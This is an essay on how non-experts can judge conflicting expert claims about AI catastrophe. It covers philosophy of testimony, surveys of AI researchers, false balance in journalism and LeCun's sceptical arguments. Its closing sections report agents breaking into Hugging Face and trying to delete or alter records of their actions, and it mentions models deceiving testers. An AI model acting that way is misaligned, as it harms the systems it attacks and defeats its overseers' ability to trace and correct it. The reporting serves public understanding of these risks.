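Goldman worried more about biases that an entire field shares, because they are harder for outsiders to see. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of the evidence for their findings. Someone could say this of AI safety researchers, who need people to take the danger seriously, or of other AI researchers, who need people to believe in the technology's promise. Asking more members of the same field would not remove such a bias.

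### Past records and the correct contrarian cluster

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of his five sources of evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today cannot tell whether it is right, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. Novices can give more weight to correct answers that are hard to guess, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient. They can also place some trust in people trained by a proven expert.

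Experts' prediction records are often hard to find, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Readers can only check related predictions, such as how quickly AI systems will improve. An expert who predicts those well may not be as good at predicting how governments or companies will respond to a dangerous system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test for dissenters in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Most people who reject a majority view are wrong, but some may have a general ability to notice when the majority is mistaken. He suggested identifying them by their views on questions that already have clear answers. Someone who was right against the majority on one such question is more likely to be right in the next dispute than someone who disagrees with everything.

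In principle, a dissenter's record can help a reader judge whether the dissenter is right this time. Suppose 20% of dissenters are perceptive and are right in 70% of their disputes with the majority, while the rest are right in only 10%. A dissenter with no known record then has a 22% chance of being right. One past success raises the chance to 48%, and two raise it to 65%. But one success and one failure leave it at 32%, so the estimate will be much too high if admirers remember only the successes.

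The test's main weakness is that the scorer may treat a disputed question as settled. One of Yudkowsky's clear cases was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Physicists still disagree about it, so scoring dissenters on questions like that measures how often they agree with the scorer. The test is more useful when events have settled the answers or both sides accept them.

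### Anderson's checklist

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more optimistic than Goldman. She argued that citizens need not understand the science behind a policy if they can reliably identify what trustworthy scientists agree on. Her criteria for individual experts cover three things:

- **Expertise.** Does the person have training in the relevant field, and do they still do research in it?
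- **Honesty.** Do they have conflicts of interest or a history of misconduct, or do they misrepresent their opponents?
- **Responsibility.** Do they submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism, or keep repeating claims that others have refuted?

The reader then checks whether the people who pass these tests agree with each other. Anderson applied the criteria to human-caused global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use them. She also acknowledged that American public opinion remained well behind the scientific consensus, so people may not use the criteria even if doing so is easy.

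These tests are harder to apply to AI. To judge expertise, a reader must first decide which field is relevant. Review by other experts is a poor filter when much of the public argument takes place in newsletters, interviews and popular books, as it does for both Marcus and Yudkowsky. If the experts who pass the tests disagree, a reader learns that the question is open but not which side to believe. The questions about honesty and responsibility remain useful, because a reader can check whether someone has quoted an opponent fairly without knowing what AI will do.

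Anderson's criteria also cover only what to believe, while many experts go on to recommend what to do. Someone might accept a researcher's estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still reject the researcher's call to halt development. Whether to halt depends partly on how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that question.

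### When a question crosses several fields

*Epistemic trespassing* means relying on expertise in one field to pass judgement in another, where one lacks the evidence or skills. The main example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Studies found no such effects, but he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers paid for his campaign.

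Ballantyne thinks trespassing is much more common than such famous cases suggest, because many questions, which he calls "hybridized", require evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI will kill everyone is surely a hybridized question, since no single kind of AI expertise covers it.

He considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which is hard to know without studying that field. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field is conclusive, though it would then be odd for informed people to still be arguing. The third is that the trespasser's skills transfer, but psychologists have found that skills transfer less readily than people expect. In one study, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. About three quarters gave a number, and one pupil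 explained that he only had to add.

Skills can transfer when two problems have the same underlying structure. Boys who learned how water bends light were quicker to adjust their aim at an underwater target when experimenters changed its depth. LeCun's comparison of AI with jet aircraft depends on a similarity of this kind. The history of aviation is relevant if AI systems fail in ways that engineers can test for in advance, as they test aircraft parts, but it is much less reassuring if a system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons need to justify their comparison in the same way.

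An obvious objection is that if a question crosses enough fields, everyone who answers it is a trespasser. Ballantyne largely accepts this, writing that "we must trespass to answer most important questions". Calling someone a trespasser therefore gives readers no reason to prefer the other side, which is trespassing too. The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* argues that Ballantyne has not shown trespassing to be bad for society on balance. Outsiders sometimes notice what a field has missed, so a rule that kept them quiet could do more harm than their mistakes.

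Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but say that good trespassers also need a sense of when to defer and to whom. Ballantyne likewise recommends working with people from other fields, as psychologists and computer scientists did in the 2024 call for action by 25 academics. But people who sign a joint warning usually choose each other because they already agree, so they are unlikely to challenge each other as much as a reader might hope.

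The most useful lesson for readers is to split a claim into parts by field. Ballantyne counts a conditional statement as part of a speaker's expertise. LeCun is therefore well within his expertise when he says what certain safeguards would do if engineers installed them, but not when he assumes that companies will install them. Likewise, a safety researcher may know that a model can deceive its testers without knowing whether that would lead to deaths.

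### Whether anyone can identify harmful dissent

Some philosophers also want to identify dissent that damages science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, accept that dissent usually helps science by exposing mistakes. But they argue that it can also waste researchers' time with endless objections, or make them afraid to study certain topics or state their conclusions firmly.

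Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures by Michael Mann and two colleagues. Two critics who were not climate scientists published objections to it. According to Biddle and Leuschner, specialists soon showed that these objections were badly flawed. An American congressman still cited press coverage of the criticism when he demanded computer code, funding details and a history of Mann's research. Mann called his response "a major time sink".

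Biddle and Leuschner proposed a test for harmful dissent that does not depend on the dissenter's motives. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and the desire for fame or money can help science by encouraging people to try different approaches. Dissent from people with no interest in the truth would probably be harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove that someone has no such interest. Biddle and Leuschner instead consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful if it meets four conditions: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, the research protects industry at the public's expense, and the risks to industry and to the public fall largely on different people.

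The tobacco industry's campaign to deny that smoking causes cancer meets all four conditions. Scepticism about AI catastrophe meets them less clearly, even if it counts as dissent. Wrongly rejecting the danger would be disastrous, and some sceptical arguments favour industry. But researchers have no established standard for estimating the probability of extinction, so it is unclear what standard a sceptic would be violating. Extinction would also kill AI companies' owners and executives, though smaller disasters might mainly hurt other people. Dissent that meets all four conditions is meant to count as harmful, but dissent can be harmful without meeting them all, so the poor fit does not show that AI scepticism is harmless.

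Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann rejected such criteria in their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*. Miller describes their objections in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*. They point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who attack childhood vaccines, act against the interests of drug companies, so the conditions about industry miss two of the clearest cases of inappropriate dissent. The two sides in a dispute may also disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one side sees a pattern in the data where the other sees noise.

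Miller tries to fix the criteria. He would call dissent inappropriate if it arose through a politically illegitimate process, if acting on it would distribute the risk of error unfairly, or if its standard of evidence was unworkable. An industry researcher's tests of genetically modified corn are an example of an unworkable standard. The researcher found that nearly all the ladybirds in an experiment had died after eight days of eating the corn, then ran another experiment, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

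Readers can check whether people on both sides of the AI debate set workable standards of evidence. A sceptic who would accept only a catastrophe as evidence of danger has set a standard that can be met only when it is too late for a warning. Someone who treats an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, could not be reassured by any result.

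The test of fairness is less useful to a novice. Miller acknowledges that the two sides sometimes disagree about which mistake would hurt people. For example, those who deny that HIV causes AIDS claim that the treatments cause the symptoms, so they would call treatment the unfair risk. Miller recommends adopting the risk assessment of the side whose view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but a novice who could identify that side would not need the test. The same difficulty arises when one person predicts extinction from uncontrolled AI and another predicts that regulation will entrench a few giant companies.

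In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, Intemann and de Melo-Martin recommend paying less attention to dissenting views and more to building justified trust between scientists and the public. A reader can decide how much to believe LeCun without first deciding whether his dissent harms science. Broad labels for dissent would also be risky in this field, because in 2009 the people warning of AI catastrophe were the dissenters.

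### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander warned against reading the arguments and believing the most convincing one. As a young man he read fringe books on ancient history by Immanuel Velikovsky and others. Each seemed obviously right until he read a rebuttal, which seemed obviously right until he read a reply. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that subject and should stick with what most historians believed, however persuasive a book seemed.

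Alexander's reasoning is another case of a likelihood ratio near 1. If a clever writer could make a false theory sound as convincing to a novice as a true one, the novice learns nothing from being convinced. This applies equally to a vivid story about how AI might escape human control and a witty column about why it never could. Alexander still thought that specialists have to be able to follow a good argument to a surprising conclusion.

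Alexander could fall back on the consensus of historians, but a reader who distrusts every argument about AI may fall back on the assumption that the world will go on much as before. That assumption favours the sceptics whether or not their arguments are good. It has usually been right, but that was before machines could do much of what AI systems now do.

Readers can limit the problem by judging for themselves only the parts of an argument they can check. They may not be able to tell whether a future system could deceive its makers, but they can notice when a writer argues that something is possible and concludes that it is likely. They can also notice when a writer shows that one route to disaster is implausible and concludes that every route is.

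## Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

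Another question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to this version of the question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

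AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
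| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Share who favoured a much slower pace of development | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can push the median from 5% to 10%. The researchers also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

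A survey with a 10% or 15% response rate may overstate concern if people who fear AI were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this objection in a post on their methods (Grace, in *FAQ*). The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which cannot be explained by people taking part because they were already worried.

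A 5% answer is harder to interpret when it comes from someone who has barely considered the subject. It may only mean that they think extinction is unlikely but can't rule it out. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough guesses, not reliable forecasts. She defends asking for them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that some do. The surveys are good evidence for that limited claim, whatever the true probability of extinction is.

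### Whether sceptics know the case they reject

Severin Field surveyed AI researchers to find out why experts disagree so much about existential risk, and in particular whether sceptics had studied the arguments they reject (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, a Cambridge programme for AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some 20 professional contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship. About 10% replied, giving him 111 respondents.

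Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows each professional group's average rating for seven of the statements.

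| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
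| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The second and last rows are compatible, and at least 20% of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 43% and 77% add up to 120%. These people think that others exaggerate the danger and also that researchers should be concerned about it. A journalist could honestly quote any of them on either side.

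The first row is probably out of date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of these, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI than Field, requiring only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the two polls are not strictly comparable.

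Field sees two worldviews in his data. People who regard AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who regard it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should worry. These beliefs plausibly go together, since someone who thinks the off switch will always work has less to fear.

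The correlations between researchers' beliefs would appear even if their views were spread evenly from one extreme to the other, so they do not show that researchers form two camps. The average answer on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, and 37% agreed that they will be. Many researchers may therefore belong to neither camp.

### A claim about ignorance

The survey's best-known finding is that the least concerned researchers know the least about AI safety. Field asked how well people knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. One such intermediate goal is protecting themselves, because a system can't fetch coffee, cure a disease or win at chess if someone has switched it off.

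According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results section, however, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. A further 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more, because the 63% includes people who recognised the term. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) repeats the mistake, stating that only 21% "had even heard of" the concept and calling this a telling detail.

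Field found that people who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Differences in familiarity therefore account for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to just below zero.

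Some of Field's stronger-sounding comparisons depend on the answers of a few people. Of the 111 respondents, 23%, or about 26, were familiar with *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those, 15%, or about four people, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Similarly, 29% of those who knew the concept of instrumental convergence thought AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. That gap would disappear if about three people changed their answers.

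A few safety researchers may also account for most of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people out of 111, or eight out of 86, the total that better fits Field's percentages for the professions. They rated the "overstated" statement 1.57 on average, far below everyone else. They may also have scored higher than the rest on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale. With a typical spread of answers, a gap of 2.5 points would be enough to produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

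Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, so it is unsurprising that they knew the vocabulary of AI safety and took the risk seriously. People may also study AI safety because they already worry about the risk, so Field's data cannot show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry.

Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. Most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. Some of the sceptics' written comments show familiarity with the arguments. One respondent complained that a text Field had given them extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that by the same reasoning, engineers who kept shrinking transistors would eventually make ones too small to be physically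 possible. That may not be a good objection to AI forecasts, but the respondent had evidently understood the forecast.

Grace's finding about people who had thought little about the topic also counts against Field's explanation. If ignorance made researchers complacent, those people should have given lower probabilities than the whole group, but their median was the same. She asked how much thought people had given the subject, not whether they knew its technical terms, so both results can be right, but hers comes from a much larger survey.

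Field also reports a reverse pattern, which gets much less attention. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with concepts from machine learning and engineering. Safety researchers, for example, knew less than other respondents about Markov random fields, a technique for modelling how many variables depend on each other. If a sceptic used this to argue that people fear AI because they do not understand how it works, the argument would be as weak as the opposite one, and for the same reasons. Around 40% of all respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, so knowing about them is hardly a minimum qualification for having an opinion about AI.

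### What happens when people study the other side

If sceptics doubt AI risk because they have not read the arguments for it, reading them should change some minds. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three contained warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

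Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Participants rated Russell's text the most favourably. Field suggests that the result reflects firm world views and perhaps some defensiveness, though a test this small could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With two groups that size, a difference between their final answers would have to be about one full point on the five-point scale to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing how much each person changed is more sensitive, but few people change a professional opinion much after reading for five minutes.

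The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave the two sides much longer to work through their disagreement. Its 2024 report describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, who were specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with exceptional results in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. Both groups studied each other's reasons and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other's view.

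This is better evidence than Field's about whether scepticism comes from ignorance, because these sceptics had heard the case at length from people who believed it. A sample of 22 cannot represent all sceptics, and people who join such a project may be unusually confident. But the project shows that someone can understand the warnings and still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the people giving them do.

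The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do great harm and how bad the harm would be. Forecasters also disagree less about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a different panel in 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

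### Polls as ammunition

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, published a poll under the title "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was responding to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He polled distinguished researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

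Etzioni had polled Stuart Russell, who answered "more than 25 years" and was worried about the risk. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. They wrote that, by his reasoning, we should also ignore the dangers of climate change that are more than 25 years away. His results would have equally supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

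Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point but less careful with their own numbers. They said Bostrom had asked the relevant question, and that more than half of the leading researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance to human-level AI being "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure combines two very different outcomes. Someone who expected AI to cause lasting unemployment could have chosen "on balance bad" without fearing for humanity's survival. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not retract his interpretation of the poll.

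A similar argument broke out over a more recent survey by researchers at University College London. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* relied on an open question about what worried researchers most, which only 3% answered with existential risk. However, malicious use was among the most common answers, at only 11%. When answers are this scattered, a low figure for one worry does not mean that researchers dismiss it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening.

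Intelligibberish shortened the finding to "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse", which drops the word "most". The other 97% could also be worried about extinction without the survey showing it. The AI Impacts figures are just as easy to distort in the other direction. Portfolio combines three versions of the question in the 2024 round and reports that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Shortening this to "half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which some respondents may have thought much more likely.

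Chatbots may also repeat the results of published polls without showing how much the respondents disagreed. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. A reader who asks several chatbots may therefore see a consensus that does not exist among researchers.

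### Testing for false balance

These surveys can be used to test the charge of false balance, by comparing sceptics' share of quotations with their share of the experts who take a side. If every article quotes one sceptic and one person who warns of AI risk, each side gets 50% of the quotations. Whether this is fair depends on what the article says they disagree about.

Field reports how many people agreed with each statement but not how many disagreed or were neutral, though his averages help narrow this down. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, 43% agreed and the average rating was 3.13. If everyone else had been neutral (a rating of 3), the average would have been at least 0.43 × 4 + 0.57 × 3, or 3.43, so some people must have disagreed. Given the standard deviation of 1.19, which measures how spread out the answers were, between about 19% and 48% disagreed. The same method shows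 that between 9% and 23% disagreed that technical researchers should be concerned.

| Claim in dispute | Experts on the sceptical side | Experts on the other side | Sceptics' share of those who take a side | Sceptics' share of quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 19–48% | 47–69% | 50% |
| Technical researchers need not be concerned | 9–23% | 77% | 10–23% | 50% |

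On the first claim, quoting one sceptic and one warner roughly reflects expert opinion, and may give sceptics slightly less than their share. On the second, it gives the sceptic at least twice the space that expert opinion would justify, and perhaps nearly five times as much. Field's percentages have a margin of error of about ten points, and the people who ignored his email might have answered differently. A ten-point error could change the first result in either direction, but would not bring expert opinion on the second claim close to an even split.

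The same test can be applied to warners using the AI Impacts numbers. In the 2024 round, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, so an article can reasonably quote one person from that group and one who puts the chance lower. But only 26% put it at 25% or higher. If an article quotes one warner from this smaller group and one sceptic who puts the chance below 25%, the warner's side gets about twice its fair share of the quotes.

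Many articles pair people who are even further apart, such as LeCun and someone who regards extinction as the most likely outcome. In the 2023 data, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Such a pair may represent the two ends in the right proportion and still leave out the many researchers in between.

The Cybernews poll suggests that only a minority dismiss the risk outright. Asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% of the 103 respondents said very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not plausible at all. The sample is small and "major risk" is vaguer than extinction, so the 8% figure is only a rough guide to how many researchers share LeCun's confidence.

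### Which experts should count

The results also depend on whom the pollster calls an expert. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares two surveys on the long-term impact of AI. In its own sample of practitioners, 33% had a favourable view, compared with 56% of the experts the Pew Research Center polled in 2025. Both groups could reasonably claim to know about AI, so a columnist could present experts as optimistic or gloomy by choosing which survey to cite.

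Safety researchers are likely to know the arguments about catastrophe best, but many probably took up the work because they already believed them. Machine-learning researchers are a broader group, and publishing at NeurIPS doesn't require any particular view about extinction, but many of them have never studied the question. Sceptics will usually prefer surveys of machine-learning researchers, while warners will prefer surveys of safety researchers, because the results favour their own side.

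Another option is to survey a panel chosen for its knowledge of many kinds of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But they counted $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. A researcher who expects AI to cause losses on that scale could agree with the panel about catastrophe and with LeCun about extinction, so the panel's answers can't show how often LeCun should be quoted.

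The people who build the most powerful systems are harder to survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in its sample, because leading companies now publish less at the conferences it takes names from. Other evidence about them is selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, says that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

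Published machine-learning researchers are the best default group to cite in a news story about what AI researchers think. AI Impacts chose them by a rule unrelated to their opinions about risk, and it reached enough of them to show how widely they disagree. A careful reporter would not present their view as the judgement of people who have studied extinction, and would give the safety researchers' answers separately.

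The choice of which researchers to count matters a great deal for the first claim in the false-balance test. Academics and industry researchers leaned slightly towards saying that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers firmly disagreed. If only safety researchers counted, quoting one sceptic for every person who warns of these risks would give sceptics far too much space. The choice matters much less for the second claim, because all three groups agreed, on average, that technical researchers should be concerned. Even among industry researchers, who were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, average agreement was 3.71 out of 5.

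## The sceptical arguments examined

Surveys measure how many researchers agree with LeCun or Hinton, but not whether either man's reasons are good. Sceptical arguments often appear in newspapers as a single sentence, so a fair test must start by filling in the missing premises.

### Whether language models can become dangerous

LeCun has long maintained that large language models are a dead end, and investors have given him $1 billion to prove it, according to the newsletter item *Yann LeCun Raised $1 Billion*. Applied to risk, his argument is roughly that an AI that could overpower humanity would have to understand the physical world and make plans in it, and that a system that learns by predicting text can't acquire that understanding, however large it grows. On this view, today's systems are therefore not on the path to catastrophe, and alarm about them is premature.

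One of his supporting reasons is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course and one of 5,000 tokens has less than 1%, so the model would almost always fail at long tasks.

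The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent. An AI agent that runs code, gets an error message and tries again can recover. If it repaired 99% of its mistakes, the chance of a correct 5,000-token answer would rise to 95%.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. Hundreds of agents took part, so these actions were not one unbroken chain. Still, agents built on language models kept working towards a goal for much longer than the formula implies.

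This doesn't refute LeCun's main claim, because breaking into a company is a long way from overpowering humanity. His argument is weaker when it infers that a system is not dangerous because it "lacks a human understanding of the world". A system that could not load a dishwasher might still be able to break into a bank. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also doubt that superintelligence is near, admit to a similar mistake in their newsletter article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They had underplayed how "jagged" AI is, meaning very good at some things and poor at others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity.

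LeCun is also trying to build what he says language models lack. If he is right about them and his company succeeds, this argument will no longer be reassuring. It is only about when to worry, and he needs a separate argument about control to show that people will never need to worry.

LeCun could make his claim easier to test by naming tasks that language models with tools will not manage by a given date. Without such a list, it is hard to say what would count against him. In November, for example, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody has verified the proof. Even if it holds up, LeCun could reply that he was talking about the physical world.

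### Alarms about earlier technologies

At the Munk Debate in 2023, LeCun listed fears that now look silly. Socrates thought that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church worried about the printing press, and some people believed that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case that year in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

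Everything on LeCun's list turned out to be safe, which is why the fears look silly. A list of asbestos, leaded petrol, thalidomide and passenger airships would suggest that people usually worry too little. To learn from history, one would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and then count how many were right. Some warnings would be hard to score even then. For example, the ozone layer survived the chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators because governments listened to the warnings and restricted those chemicals.

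A sceptic can repair the argument by including the harmful technologies and pointing out that none of them caused human extinction, but this supports only a modest conclusion. If something has happened in none of *n* independent cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability in the next case is below about 3/*n*. A hundred major technologies without an extinction would put the limit for the next one at roughly 3%, which is not negligible when everyone's life is at stake. Even this limit assumes that AI is a typical technology, which is the point in dispute. It also ignores a selection effect, since any record people can examine will show no human extinction, however likely one was.

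### Control as an engineering problem

When LeCun calls safety an engineering problem, he has to assume that failures come from particular faults that engineers can repair, and that companies will repair them before the stakes get too high. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to both assumptions, but people have drawn very different lessons from it.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, in which agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Both descriptions can be true. People set the goal, but the agents chose the means, and some tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. Fears about control have always been mainly about the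 means, so knowing that a person set the goal does little to ease them.

The important disagreement is about what caused the behaviour. If the sandbox was the only problem, a better one will solve it. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the behaviour. If so, the model would still look for gaps in a better sandbox.

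METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour and whether companies' fixes address its root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood Research could not settle either question in their own review of the July incident. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

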